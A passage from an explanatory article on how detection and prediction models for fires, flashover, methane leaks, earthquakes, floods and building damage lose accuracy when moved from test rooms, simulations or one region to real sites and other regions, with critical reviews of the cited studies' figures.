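The model trained only in the standard room raised many false alarms, even though it was tested in the same room three months later. Solórzano and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training tests. Adding the chamber data gave the model more examples of nuisances and greatly reduced the false alarms. Training on chamber data alone worked poorly for detecting fires, partly because the team had not burned PVC pipe or electronics in the chamber. They had burned PVC-insulated cable there, but it released less gas, more slowly, than the plastic fires in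 the room.

The team reports three false alarms for the combined model. The February campaign contained eight nuisance tests, so the model would have ignored only 62% of them, but the published figure is 81%, which fits 13 out of 16. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. The combined training set is also more than twice as large as the room set, so part of the gain may come from having more tests. Training a model on 34 additional room tests would show how much.

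A harder test is to train a model only in a chamber and then use it in a full-size room. Researchers tried this with a chamber of about 1 m³ and an EN 54 room of 280 m³. They burned wood, cable, cotton and candle wax in both, and trained a classifier to identify which of the four was burning. They first used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the combinations of sensor readings that best separate the four fires in the chamber data, and applied the same combinations in the room. The classifier was right 53% to 69% of the time, depending on the sensor's position, compared with 25% for guessing. The two worst positions were close to a wall.

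Much of the confusion was between candles and wood, and it came from scaling down the fires. The miniature candle was a scrap of cotton soaked in wax, and the cotton kept smouldering after the wax had burned away, much as wood does.

The researchers then added a small amount of labelled data from the room using TrAdaBoost, which gives less weight to chamber readings that conflict with the new ones. Adding 5% of the room data raised average accuracy to 87% when the added readings came from the same sensor position as the test readings. When the added readings came from one position and the test covered all of them, 5% still helped, but 30% left average accuracy about the same as with no room data because the model had overfitted to that position. The added readings also seem to come from the same burns as the test readings, so the 87% may be too high for a new fire. The experiment shows how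 well the model can identify a fire but not how well it can distinguish one from a nuisance source such as hairspray, because it included no nuisance sources.

### Predicting flashover in one house

Flashover models have relied more heavily on simulation. NIST's model P-Flash uses temperatures from heat detectors in each room of a house. The detectors in a burning room fail well before flashover, so the model has to infer that room's conditions from the neighbouring rooms. *Development of a Flashover Prediction Model for Compartment Fires*, by Tam, Wang and colleagues, describes the first version, which reconstructed the missing temperatures before making the prediction. It used 1,000 simulated fires and scored about 81% on future flashovers.

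In *Predicting Flashover Occurrence Using Surrogate Temperature Data*, Fu, Tam and colleagues used a neural network that learns how much weight to give each room. They trained it on most of 5,041 simulated fires in a three-bedroom house and tested it on 504 others. For each fire they chose equal numbers of moments with and without a flashover in the next 30 or 60 seconds, so guessing would score 50%. The network scored 81.8% at 30 seconds and 86.5% at 60 seconds.

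They then tested the 30-second network on 13 real fires that Underwriters Laboratories had set in a house with the same floor plan. Overall accuracy fell to about 75% and varied widely by room. The network was correct at every moment tested in the kitchen. Of the four bedroom flashovers, it predicted one 15 seconds ahead and none 30 seconds ahead. It gave no false alarms in the bedroom, but this means little because it almost never gave a warning there.

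Fu and colleagues attribute the bedroom failures to the enclosure effect. The simulation takes as input the rate at which each piece of furniture gives off heat, which researchers usually measure by burning the item in the open. In a closed bedroom, the hot surroundings heat the mattress further, so it burns faster. Temperatures in the real bedrooms rose nearly twice as fast as in the training data.

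Before training, the team had checked its simulator against two real fires from gas burners, whose heat output the experimenters control directly. The simulated temperatures were off by about 30 °C in one experiment and 10 °C in the other, which showed that the simulator could predict how a known fire heats a house. The check could not have revealed the model's failure, which came from the assumption about how a mattress burns.

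Tam, Fu and colleagues, in *Real-Time Flashover Prediction Model for Multi-Compartment Building Structures*, built a second version, P-Flashv2, with more than 110,000 simulated fires in the same house, of which 25,853 reached flashover. They let doors open at random times and windows break from the heat. They also placed some fires against walls and in corners, where the simulator doubles or quadruples the heat output, and included more fast-growing fires.

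| Model | Floor plans | Simulated fires, 30 s ahead | Simulated fires, 60 s ahead | 13 real fires, 30 s ahead | 13 real fires, 60 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Flash (neural network) | 1 | 81.8% | 86.5% | about 75% | not reported |
| P-Flashv2 | 1 | 87.7% | 89.5% | 82.7% | 85.6% |
| FlashNet | 17 | 92.1% | not reported | not tested | not tested |

The real-fire scores improved, but false alarms became more common. With the 30-second setting, P-Flashv2 correctly predicted every real flashover, including those in the bedroom. But it was correct at only 70% of the moments when flashover was not imminent, compared with 89% for P-Flash. The worst false alarms came from two kitchen fires that never reached flashover. With the 60-second setting, P-Flashv2 wrongly predicted flashover at six of eight moments in one fire and four of eight in the other.

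Both fires started in cabinets above the floor, with all exterior doors and windows closed, and died down for lack of oxygen. All the fires in the training data started on the floor. Up to 150 °C, where the detectors cut out, the temperatures in these two fires looked very similar to those in the two kitchen fires that did flash over. More training data might not fully solve this, because the difference appears mainly after the detectors have failed.

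Fu and colleagues describe all 13 experiments as flashover fires, but Tam and colleagues say two of the kitchen fires never flashed over. If Tam and colleagues are right, the first model's perfect record on kitchen flashovers is based on only two fires.

The team did not train either model on the 13 fires. But by the time it published the second model, it knew where the first had failed on those fires, so they were no longer a completely independent test.

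### Other houses

Thirteen fires in one house give some idea of how a model's accuracy varies from fire to fire, since they differ in the room, the burning item and which doors were open. They cannot show how accuracy varies from house to house. A model that is right 83% of the time in this house might do much better or much worse in another.

This house is also a favourable case, since its rooms, doors and windows match those in the simulation. Another house could differ in ceiling height, wall material, furniture or number of rooms. P-Flashv2 needs retraining before it can run in a building with a different number of detectors. The simulator divides each room into a hot upper layer and a cooler lower one, each at a uniform temperature, and Tam and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail in spaces as large as a warehouse or as small as a closet.

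FlashNet was NIST's attempt to cover many buildings with one model. Tam, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *A spatial temporal graph neural network model for predicting flashover*, represented a house as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, so that the same network could handle different numbers of rooms. According to NIST's *AI May Come to the Rescue of Future Firefighters*, the team simulated more than 41,000 fires in 17 kinds of home, using nearly 25,000 for training and the rest for tuning and testing. FlashNet's highest accuracy was 92.1%, with 30 seconds' warning, and it outperformed five other models, including the team's earlier one.

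The 92.1% accuracy was measured on simulated fires, and the simulations could share the errors that the bedroom fires exposed. Varying the floor plan does not correct an error in a mattress's simulated burning rate. How well the score predicts performance in a home outside the 17 floor plans also depends on how the data are split, because a test is easier when training includes other fires from the same plans than when whole plans are held out. Tam told NIST that a full test would require the team to build and burn its own structures with real sensors inside.

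Fan, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cost-Effective Data-driven Approach to Flashover Prediction across Diverse Residential Layouts*, train a model called gFlashNet on some layouts and then fine-tune it on a new one. They report high accuracy with much less data than usual, which could make it easier to adapt a model to each building. But researchers can't burn an occupied house to collect the extra data, so in practice the fine-tuning would also have to rely on simulations.

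### Occupied buildings

Published tests of these models in occupied buildings are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. Recent work still depends largely on simulations and staged fires. For example, in *Refined Deep Learning-Based Time-Series Surrogate Model*, Ji and Suzuki (2026) trained a network to imitate a fire simulator and compared it with full-scale test data. According to *BiLSTM-LN-SA* (2025), which proposes a new model for detectors with several sensors, existing methods still have high false alarm rates and adapt poorly to complex environments.

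An occupied building would be a good place to measure false alarms, though not the probability of detection, since it might not have a fire for decades. A detector could record for months with its siren disconnected, alongside the building's certified alarms, while people cook, shower, paint and clean. This would cost far less than burning a house, and researchers could repeat it in dozens of buildings to see how much the false alarm rate varies between them.

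## Background activity, in gas leak monitors at test centres and working sites

Gas leak monitors have had a trial in working conditions, which fire detectors still lack. In 2022 and 2023, a team from Colorado State University released metered amounts of natural gas at oil and gas sites in full operation, where the operators had installed commercial methane monitors. Some of the same products had also gone through controlled tests at METEC, the university's test centre, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Working sites have compressors, heaters and gas-driven valves that give off methane in normal use, whereas the only methane at METEC came from the test releases.

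### From concentration and wind to a leak rate

The most common type of fixed monitor is a point sensor network. At METEC, each network had 6 to 18 methane sensors spread around the equipment, plus an instrument that measured wind speed and direction. Other fixed monitors scan the site with a laser or an infrared camera.

A sensor measures the concentration of methane where it stands, and software has to work out how much gas is escaping somewhere upwind. Fasasi (2025), in *Single-Blind Controlled Release Testing*, describes a widely used method, the Gaussian plume model. It treats the gas as a plume that drifts with the wind and spreads out in a bell curve, both sideways and vertically:

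C = Q / (2π u σy σz) · exp(−y²/2σy²) · [exp(−(z−H)²/2σz²) + exp(−(z+H)²/2σz²)]

C is the concentration at the sensor, Q the leak rate and u the wind speed. The sensor is y metres to the side of the plume's centre line and z metres above the ground, and the leak is at height H. The spreads σy and σz grow with distance from the leak. The last term accounts for gas that rebounds from the ground. The software measures C and u, estimates the rest and solves for Q.

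Suppose a leak releases 1 kg of methane an hour at ground level, 100 metres upwind of a ground-level sensor. The wind blows at 3 metres per second, and the plume's standard deviation at the sensor's distance is 8 metres across the wind (σy) and 5 metres vertically (σz). The sensor reads about 1.1 parts per million above the background of roughly 2 parts per million. If the wind turns by nine degrees, the centre of the plume passes 16 metres to one side of the sensor and the excess falls to 0.15 parts per million. If the wind instrument reads half the true speed, the estimated leak rate is half the true rate.

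A site has many possible sources. According to *Performance Evaluation of Fixed-Point Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2025), by staff of the monitor maker Project Canary, software handles this by simulating the concentration that each piece of equipment would produce at each sensor, then searching for the combination of leak rates that best fits the readings. The paper describes alert methods ranging from a fixed concentration threshold to machine learning.

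Makers keep their algorithms secret, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a monitor contains a trained model. Distribution shift can affect the monitor either way, because somebody chose its thresholds and settings using data from particular sites.

### The single-blind test at METEC

METEC covers eight acres and holds retired wellheads, separators and tanks, with leak points hidden in valves and flanges. Ilonze, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the progress of the performance of continuous monitoring solutions*, tested nine monitors there over 11 weeks, day and night. Each experiment had one to five simultaneous releases at a steady rate, then a pause for the air to clear. Releases ranged from 6 grams to 7.1 kg of methane an hour and lasted between 0.4 and 10.2 hours.

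The makers decided how many sensors to install and where, then ran their systems remotely. They emailed METEC a report for each leak, giving its start time and the equipment it came from. Most systems sent these reports automatically, but some relied on staff, who occasionally took days or weeks.

The team first paired releases with reports that identified the right piece of equipment at the right time. It then paired the remaining releases with reports that identified the right group of equipment, and finally with any report at the right time. Unpaired releases counted as missed, and unpaired reports counted as false. A monitor that attributed a single leak to two pieces of equipment therefore scored one correct detection and one false report. For seven of the nine monitors, at least half of the false reports were extras of this kind. These might not matter to an operator who only wants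 to know whether the site is leaking.

To draw a probability-of-detection curve, the team sorted the releases by size into groups of roughly 30 to 50 and calculated the share detected in each group. It then fitted a power curve, p = a·q^b, where p is the probability of detection and q is the release rate. The 90% detection limit is the rate at which the curve reaches 0.9. The team adjusted release rates during the test to fill in parts of the curve with little data. Detection limits above the largest tested rate are less reliable, partly because a power curve keeps rising past 100%.

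*Controlled Testing of Next Generation Leak Detection and Quantification Solutions* (Ilonze, 2025) combined the results for 16 monitors tested between 2021 and 2023. Its probability-of-detection curves gave 90% detection limits for 13 of them, from 1.3 to 64.4 kg an hour, but only five of these limits were within the range of release rates tested. The monitor with the lowest limit missed just 12% of releases, but 83% of its reports were false. Another monitor sent two reports during 748 releases.

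Eleven of the 16 monitors were significantly less likely to detect a release as the wind grew stronger, and nine were more likely to detect longer releases. Detection could also be slow. In the 2023 tests, the average time to detection was under five hours for four of the nine monitors. *Continuous Monitoring Protocol* (Zimmerle, 2023) measures this time from the start of a release to the first report that reaches the test centre.

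Seven products were retested 3 to 13 months after their first test. The four continuous monitors among them were retested after about a year.

| Monitor | 90% detection limit (kg/h), 2022 → 2023 | Releases missed, 2022 → 2023 | Reports that were false, 2022 → 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.7 → no estimate | 31% → 54% | 60% → 48% |
| B | 64.4 → 5.5 | 61% → 49% | 31% → 8% |
| D | 5.7 → 3.9 | 41% → 31% | 10% → 7% |
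| F | 3.8 → 6.2 | 30% → 27% | 23% → 11% |

Monitors B, D and F missed fewer releases in the second test and sent a smaller share of false reports. F's detection limit rose, but the uncertainty ranges for the two years overlap widely. One of A's sensors failed during that test. Better software may explain much of the improvement, but the 2023 releases were also larger and longer on average, and the wind was calmer. The makers also had a year to study their METEC results, and some of what they learned may apply only there.

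### Releases at eleven working sites

Ilonze used the METEC curves to simulate how the monitors would perform on leaks measured in the field. This assumes that a monitor is as likely to detect a leak of a given size at a working site as at METEC. The Colorado State team's field campaign tested that assumption directly.

The team made 165 releases at seven production sites and four gathering stations, which collect gas from many wells. The sites were in four gas-producing basins in Wyoming, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Texas. A mobile rig took gas from the operator's pipes and released it at a metered rate from a place where a leak might occur. The team called these challenge releases because each added a known amount of methane to an unknown amount from the site's normal operation.

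The study tested seven point sensor products from six makers, though not every product was at every site. The team had planned to keep most releases below 2 kg an hour, the usual range for leaks from single components. When the monitors detected these poorly, it added larger releases, up to 24.1 kg an hour. The average release rate was 5.2 kg an hour, more than three times the average in METEC's 2023 tests. The releases lasted 68 minutes on average and four hours at most.

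Three products did not provide data that the team could use to score detections reliably. The team scored the other four leniently. Three of those four reported a leak rate of zero much or most of the time, so any estimate above zero during a release counted as a detection, even if the methane came from another source. The fourth never reported zero, so any estimate above its usual average counted.

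Even so, none of the four reached a 90% probability of detection anywhere in the tested range, and none had a curve similar to its METEC curve. The team could not calculate false positive rates because an alarm between releases might have come from a real leak or from normal operation.

The team also compared the estimates made during releases with those made in the weeks before and after. About 15% of the estimates during releases stood out from a monitor's usual readings, compared with 6% at other times. A chi-squared test found no difference between release and non-release periods in 11 of the 19 combinations of site and monitor across the four products. Readings taken minutes apart tend to be alike, which makes this test more likely to find differences that aren't real, so 11 may be an underestimate. But when the team sorted the estimates more coarsely, into zero, roughly right and far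 off, the pattern differed between periods in 18 of the 19 combinations, so the monitors were not completely insensitive to releases.

The estimated leak rates were uncorrelated with release size (rank correlation −0.03). Three products together produced 50 estimates of 100 kg an hour or more during releases, although no release exceeded 25 kg an hour.

### Possible causes of the drop

Operating emissions are an obvious possible cause, because they raise the background and make it more variable. The team had no independent measurement of these emissions, so it used each monitor's average between releases as the baseline. These baselines varied widely between products at the same site. Two of the four scored products also reported zero more than half the time, although the sites had running equipment. Too much background gas would have made those two report high rates instead. Their software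 may subtract too much background, or the gas may not be reaching their sensors.

Every product that had been tested at METEC also had more sensors per acre there than at any of the working sites. The METEC test area covered about 1.5 acres, while the production sites averaged 3.5 acres and the gathering stations 10.4. Eight sensors, a common number at METEC, would be about five per acre there and fewer than one per acre at an average gathering station. Ilonze and colleagues found that monitors with more sensors did not have lower detection limits, but they compared different products, all with closely spaced sensors. Their result is weak evidence of how one product would perform when spread over seven times the area.

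The effect of spacing is hard to separate from that of installation. At METEC the makers placed their own sensors, while at the working sites the operators did, usually with general advice such as putting them at the corners. The three differences occurred together, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

Differences in how detections were reported probably explain less. At METEC, the makers decided what counted as a detection, sometimes with help from staff. In the field, the team worked from the dashboards that operators see, and nobody had switched on the automatic alerts. But a monitor that estimates a rate of zero throughout a release would probably not send an alert, so the missing alerts cannot account for most of the misses. The makers' staff might still have noticed something in the raw readings.

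The short duration of the field releases is not a convincing explanation either, because most METEC releases also lasted less than four hours. However, the field releases all took place between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., when sunshine stirs the air and dilutes a plume more quickly, while METEC also tested at night.

Sensors downwind of a release, typically about 100 metres away, gave unusually high raw readings 5% of the time, compared with 1% for the others. So some gas reached the sensors, but the signal was weak and the software extracted little from it. The team suggests better algorithms and more sensors closer to the equipment.

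An inexpensive experiment would help separate the effects of sensor spacing and background emissions. The makers could rerun their software on the METEC recordings with data from only two or three sensors, which would show the effect of spacing without background emissions. METEC could then repeat the releases with simulated operating emissions and the full set of sensors.

### A monitor that did well at working sites

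*Validation Testing of Continuous Laser Methane Monitoring* (2025) reports much better results for a different kind of monitor, made by LongPath Technologies. It sends a laser beam to mirrors around a site and measures methane along the path. An operator used it at 46 sites in two US basins for about a year. The operator tried to confirm each alert by looking for a leak, an open hatch or another fault. To find leaks the system had missed, staff inspected every site in one basin daily with a gas camera for three months. The operator confirmed 98% of the alerts, and the false positive and false negative rates were both 3%.

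The operator also ran challenge releases of 4.4 to 15 kg an hour on top of normal emissions. The estimated rates followed the true ones closely, with an R² of 0.90 and a slope of 1.2.

These results suggest that some monitors can detect leaks despite background activity. A plume is more likely to cross a beam that spans a site than to reach one of a few separate point sensors. But the challenge releases were fairly large, and the 3% miss rate only covers leaks that the operator found by other means. Cameras can also miss leaks, and a daily inspection can miss one that lasts an hour. LongPath staff wrote the paper, although the operator designed and carried out the field tests.

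### Test sites in France and Texas

The oil company TotalEnergies runs a test site called TADI in south-western France. *Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies* (McManemin, Juéry and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of eight commercial systems there over four weeks in 2024. Three were fixed monitors, and the rest used drones or satellites. The site is in an active industrial area, and some participants noticed methane that may have come from neighbouring sites.

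All three fixed monitors detected more than 80% of the releases, with at most one false positive each. Their 90% detection limits ranged from under 1 kg to 25 kg an hour. But the test was easier than METEC's in one important way, because the organisers announced the start and end of every 45-minute period by radio. The participants did not know the rate or location of a release, or whether any gas was flowing, but they knew which readings to examine. McManemin and colleagues warn that this may make detection look better than it is.

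Estimating the rate was harder, and two of the three fixed monitors greatly underestimated it. After seeing the true rates, the oilfield services company SLB traced its errors to a wind instrument in a sheltered spot. Another maker, Sensirion, found that its plume model does not fully apply when the wind is slower than 1.5 metres per second. *From research to reality* (McManemin, Juéry and colleagues, 2026) reports that five academic teams using vans and aircraft during the same campaign also had trouble when the wind was below 2 metres per second.

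Fasasi's test ran for 57 days in south Texas in 2024 and involved one laser-based point sensor network. The network's maker knew where the gas would come out, but not when or how much. The release point was about 16 metres from the sensors, while the typical distance in the field campaign was 100 metres. If a plume's width and height both grow in proportion to distance, the concentration at 16 metres is about 40 times that at 100 metres.

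The monitor reported every 15 minutes whether the leak rate was above 2.5 kg an hour. It was correct for 349 of the 408 intervals in which the rate was higher, or 86%, and its 90% detection limit was 5.5 kg an hour. It gave nine false positives, all while gas was flowing at less than 2.5 kg an hour, and none in the 4,553 intervals with no release. The site was near active production but had little background methane of its own, so the test is better evidence of the monitor's sensitivity than of its false-alarm rate at a busy site.

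The Texas limit falls within the 3.9 to 6.2 kg an hour that the four best monitors achieved at METEC in 2023. Both tests placed sensors close to the equipment, with almost no other methane in the air, so their results could agree and still mislead about working sites.

Most monitors at METEC detected less in stronger wind, while the Texas monitor's 90% detection limit improved from 5.5 to 3.8 kg an hour when the wind exceeded 2 metres per second. These results can both be true, because gas drifts unpredictably and plume models break down in very light wind, while strong wind makes the plume narrow and dilute. A regression that assumes a steady trend, like METEC's, cannot show whether detection is best at a moderate wind speed.

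Comparing one product across facilities would be more informative. SLB, Sensirion and the camera maker Sensia took part in both METEC's 2023 tests and the TADI campaign, but METEC identifies products only by letter, so outsiders cannot match the two sets of results.

### Adding operating emissions to the test

In April 2025, METEC released a new protocol, developed with TADI, that addresses several of these differences. The centre now simulates the emissions of normal operation and adds leaks to them. Makers must install their sensors as they would for a customer and state their detection thresholds in advance.

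Cheptonui, Levin and Zimmerle tested three monitors under the revised protocol. All three underestimated total methane, by 41% to 82%. One reported 244 kg when the centre had released 1,063 kg. Detection took between 5.5 and 21.2 hours, and the team could not estimate a probability-of-detection curve for two of the monitors. These results look more like those from the working sites than like METEC's earlier results. But the protocol changed the background, the equipment layout and the installation rules together, so the tests don't isolate the effect of background emissions.

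Project Canary reports a better result from a 28-day METEC trial in 2024 with a varying baseline. Its monitor estimated 673 kg of methane when the centre had released 700 kg, an error of 4%. Individual 15-minute estimates were off by an average of 0.66 kg an hour, which is large compared with the average rate of 1.2 kg an hour for most of the trial. Over 12-hour periods the average error fell to 0.34 kg an hour, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. The monitor also tended to attribute emissions to too many pieces of equipment, reporting an average of 2.9 active sources when there were 1.9.

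| Test | Other methane in the air | Length of releases | 90% detection limit (kg/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEC, 2023 | None from the site | 0.4 to 10.2 hours | 3.9 to 18.2, for eight of nine monitors |
| Eleven working sites, 2022–2023 | Operating equipment, unmetered | 10 minutes to 4 hours | Not reached, with releases up to 24.1 |
| TADI, 2024, fixed monitors | Some, possibly from nearby industry | 45 minutes, announced | Under 1 to 25 |
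| South Texas, 2024 | Little | 15 minutes to 3 hours | 5.5 |
| METEC, revised protocol | Simulated operating emissions | Varied | No curve for two of three monitors |

METEC now also lets makers leave their monitors on site for three months or longer to collect training data. Makers can request a single-blind test during the same stay, but by then they may have months of readings from the same equipment, terrain and winds. A good score would show that the monitor works at METEC, but not necessarily at a customer's site that its training data doesn't cover.

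### What this means for US rules

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets oil and gas operators use continuous monitors to look for leaks. A monitor must produce a valid emission rate at least once every 12 hours. The operator must act if average emissions exceed the site's baseline by more than 1.6 kg an hour over 90 days or 21 kg an hour over seven days. For sites with only wellheads, the 90-day limit is 1.2 kg an hour.

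The rule also requires a monitor to be able to detect a leak of 0.40 kg an hour. Ilonze found that seven of the 16 monitors tested at METEC had at least a 50% chance of detecting a leak that small, but none reached the 99% confidence in the EPA's definition. Most of the monitors in the 2023 tests did meet the requirement to be out of service less than 10% of the time.

The long averages make the rule more forgiving than a test of whether a monitor detects a one-hour release. Over 90 days the wind blows from many directions, so a plume has more chances to cross a sensor, and random errors shrink. But averaging does not remove a consistent bias. If a monitor reports only 23% of the true emissions, as one did under METEC's revised protocol, a leak would have to reach about 7 kg an hour before the monitor showed 1.6. For the least and most biased of the three monitors, the figures would be about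 2.7 and 8.9 kg an hour. These figures assume that the bias is the same at every emission rate.

The field campaign could not test whether monitors meet the 90-day standard, because its longest release lasted four hours. Project Canary's 28-day trial was also too short, as its paper acknowledges. A direct test would need a steady release of 1.6 kg of methane an hour for 90 days at a working site, or about 3.5 tonnes in total.

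## Change of region

Developers can avoid staged events by training models on records of real earthquakes, floods and damaged buildings. But these records come from particular places, and the patterns a model learns from them may not hold elsewhere, just as patterns learned in a laboratory may not hold in the field.

Several things change at once between regions. Rock layers scatter and absorb seismic waves, so waves from the same earthquake can arrive sharply at one station and gradually at another. Thorossian warns that a model may then learn the spectral "fingerprint" of a station instead of the properties of the source. Soil, slope and vegetation alter how the ground appears in camera and satellite radar images. Towns differ in roofs and street layouts, and background noise ranges from traffic to breaking surf. Labeling habits also vary by region, so two agencies may label the same recording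 differently.

### Earthquake detectors on unfamiliar data

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground, P waves and slower S waves. The time between their arrivals indicates how far away the earthquake was, so a monitoring network must detect each wave, identify its type and time its arrival precisely. Analysts used to mark these arrivals, called picks, by hand, but neural networks now do much of the marking.

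Münchmeyer, Woollam and colleagues (2021), in *Which picker fits my data?*, trained six such networks separately on eight datasets and tested each trained network on the others. Six of the datasets contain only fairly near earthquakes. Four of these cover the Swiss region, Italy, northern Chile and southern California, and two draw on many parts of the world. The remaining two datasets, from the German GEOFON programme and the US National Earthquake Information Center (NEIC), consist mostly of distant earthquakes, often thousands of kilometres away.

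For detection, networks had to classify whether a 30-second recording contained the start of an event. Performance fell only slightly when networks were tested on a different dataset of near earthquakes. PhaseNet had an average AUROC of 0.947 on datasets it had not trained on, and three other networks scored 0.93 to 0.94. On their own datasets, the same four networks averaged 0.94 to 0.96. Those last averages include distant earthquakes, which are harder to detect, so the true loss is probably a little larger than this difference.

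Telling P waves from S waves was less robust. The team scored this task with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and 0 for guessing. EQTransformer, a network that reads 60 seconds of recording at a time, averaged 0.98 on its own data and 0.95 on other datasets of near earthquakes. GPD, which reads only four seconds, fell from 0.95 to 0.76, and PhaseNet, whose predictions also rest on about four seconds, fell from 0.94 to 0.82. P waves come before S waves in every region, so a network that uses a full minute of recording can use their order, while one that uses only a few seconds has to rely on the shape of each wave, which varies more from place to place.

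Networks trained on near earthquakes transferred poorly to distant ones. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 on GEOFON, where networks trained on GEOFON itself reached 0.85 to 0.99. Networks trained on NEIC's distant earthquakes did well on GEOFON.

### Why distance mattered more than geography

The Earth absorbs high-frequency vibrations more strongly than low-frequency ones, so waves from a distant earthquake arrive with mostly low frequencies and a gradual start. In one example, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake was recorded about 7,300 kilometres away, and its waves took roughly four seconds per cycle. Networks trained on GEOFON data timed its arrival to within 0.2 seconds, but those trained on Italian earthquakes missed it.

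Münchmeyer and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the networks recordings with fewer samples per second. The networks had trained on 100 samples per second and get no information about the time between samples. At 20 samples per second, a wave at 0.25 cycles per second therefore gives them the same input as a wave at 1.25 cycles per second would at the usual rate. With this change, GPD trained on Italian data reached an AUROC of 0.908 on GEOFON, better than GPD trained on GEOFON at the usual rate but well below EQTransformer trained on GEOFON, at 0.986. Timing of P waves also improved, but usually more than a fifth of the picks were still off by over 1.5 seconds.

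A standard correction for covariate shift would probably have done less. Thorossian describes importance weighting, which gives each training example x the weight

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x)

If snowy scenes make up 2% of the training images and 20% of the images in use, weighting counts each snowy training image ten times. It only works if the training set contains some snowy images. A dataset of nearby earthquakes has hardly any waves with a four-second cycle, so there is almost nothing to weight. Resampling avoids this problem by moving the new signals into the range that the training data already cover.

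The 2021 results somewhat overstate how well the models would transfer to a real installation. The team chose decision thresholds, and the best of three training settings, using labelled data from the target dataset, which a region without a detector would not have. The choice of threshold affects the scores for telling P from S, but not AUROC. The team also used short, preselected recordings, so the scores give little information about false alarms over months of a region's own noise.

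### What has improved since 2021

A more recent test comes from the northeastern United States, which has few earthquakes and widely spaced stations. Wang and Waldhauser (2025), in *Challenges and Lessons Learned from Applying Machine Learning Models to Seismic Monitoring*, applied PhaseNet to the earthquakes that followed a magnitude 4.8 shock at Tewksbury, New Jersey, in 2024. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (the share of real events found):

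F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original PhaseNet, trained on Northern California, scored about 0.5. Wang and Waldhauser again attribute this to distance, since the recordings came from farther away than the local ones in the training data and had very different waveforms. The researchers then retrained the network on more than two decades of picks by the region's analysts and added information about the signal's frequency content. The new version, PhaseNet-TF, scored about 0.9.

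The training data and the network changed together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the frequency information. Earthquakes in one sequence also start near one another and send their waves along similar paths, so a score on the Tewksbury sequence is less informative about an earthquake elsewhere, such as in Maine.

The same team monitors Axial Seamount, a submarine volcano with frequent small earthquakes. There the detector has to separate earthquakes from whale calls, ocean noise and the sounds of lava meeting seawater, which would all be rare in a dataset recorded on land. The team built a separate real-time system for the site, which also classifies the sounds. Wang and Waldhauser conclude that retraining for each region is often necessary, even for models meant to work everywhere.

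Progress has mainly been in adapting networks to new regions, where they can recover most of their accuracy if analysts have been labelling earthquakes there for years. Thorossian thinks a network that first learns the general structure of seismic recordings from large archives would then need only a small labelled set from the new region. A fair test would be to count how many local labels such a network needs to match PhaseNet-TF.

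### Floods in six biomes

Radar satellites can map floods through cloud. Calm open water looks dark in their images because it reflects the pulse away from the satellite. However, dry sand can also look dark, and water under trees can look bright. A flood-mapping model trained on a temperate floodplain may therefore fail in a desert or a rainforest.

*Cross-Biome Transferability of SAR-based Flood Mapping with Random Forests* (Hosch and Dasgupta, 2026) compares 18 floods, three in each of six biomes, including deserts, tropical rainforest and temperate grassland. The models are random forests with 14 input features. Most are radar measurements and their changes over time, and the others describe land cover and the shape of the terrain.

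The study has two nested tests. In the within-biome test, the model trains on two floods and maps the third flood in the same biome. In the between-biome test, it trains on the 15 floods in five biomes and maps the three floods in the sixth. The researchers repeat both tests ten times because random forest results vary from run to run.

Hosch and Dasgupta's preliminary results, from some of the biomes, show large differences in how well models transfer. In some cases the model trained on other biomes did better than the one trained in the same biome. This does not show that biome matters little, because the same-biome model was trained on two floods and the other on 15. Two floods are a narrow basis for training even when they come from the right kind of landscape, and 15 probably include some conditions that resemble the target. Hosch and Dasgupta could separate the two effects by also training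 on two floods from other biomes. A result in favour of the larger, mixed set would still be useful to an agency with no past flood data from its own biome.

### From an earthquake in Türkiye to a fire on Maui

After a disaster, satellite images can show within a day or so which buildings have collapsed, but nobody has time to label thousands of local buildings and train a new model. Soleimani-Babakamali, Soleimani and colleagues (2025), in *Turkiye Earthquake to Maui Wildfire*, tested how well a model trained in one region works in another without local labels. They trained on images of Antakya, a Turkish city devastated by the 2023 earthquakes, and tested on Lahaina, the Hawaiian town that burned in August 2023.

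The team divided Antakya into 5,679 blocks of about 150 by 150 metres and marked damaged and collapsed areas by hand. It trained a convolutional network and a transformer-based network, each with three sets of inputs. The first set contained only satellite images. The second added a map of changes between images taken before and after the disaster. The third added a map of likely damage that NASA publishes after major disasters.

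The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the two classes, for telling damaged from undamaged buildings in Lahaina. About 69% of the buildings there were damaged, so tossing a coin for each building would score about 0.48.

| Input | Convolutional network | Transformer network |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images only | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Images and change map | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Images and NASA damage map | 0.52 | 0.54 |
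| Vote among all six networks | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Vote, with each image also rotated | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The last two rows each have a single score because they combine both kinds of network. The change map helped both networks. The NASA map helped the weaker network but made the stronger one much worse. The vote among six networks did no better than the best single network.

Nearly all of the final gain came from rotating the images. The team ran the networks on each image at four angles, a quarter turn apart, and overlaid the results. A satellite image has no natural top or bottom, so the output should not depend on the angle. For some Lahaina blocks it did, which suggests that the networks had partly learned how buildings are oriented along Antakya's streets.

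Grading damage severity was harder. With three classes (undamaged, damaged and collapsed), the transformer network scored 0.40 using images alone, and the rotated vote scored 0.82.

These results come from a single pair of cities, and both the hazard and the region changed between them. Either the switch from earthquake to fire damage or the difference between Antakya's and Lahaina's buildings could have caused the initial drop. The team also compared all its methods on Lahaina, so the rotated vote needs testing on a second unseen disaster before 0.87 can count as its expected score.

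### Landmines in two countries and on one campus

With landmines, researchers can change the region while keeping the hazard the same. The PFM-1, or butterfly mine, is a small plastic mine that aircraft and rockets scatter over wide areas. Metal detectors often miss it, but it is visible to a camera on a drone or ground robot if it lies on the surface.

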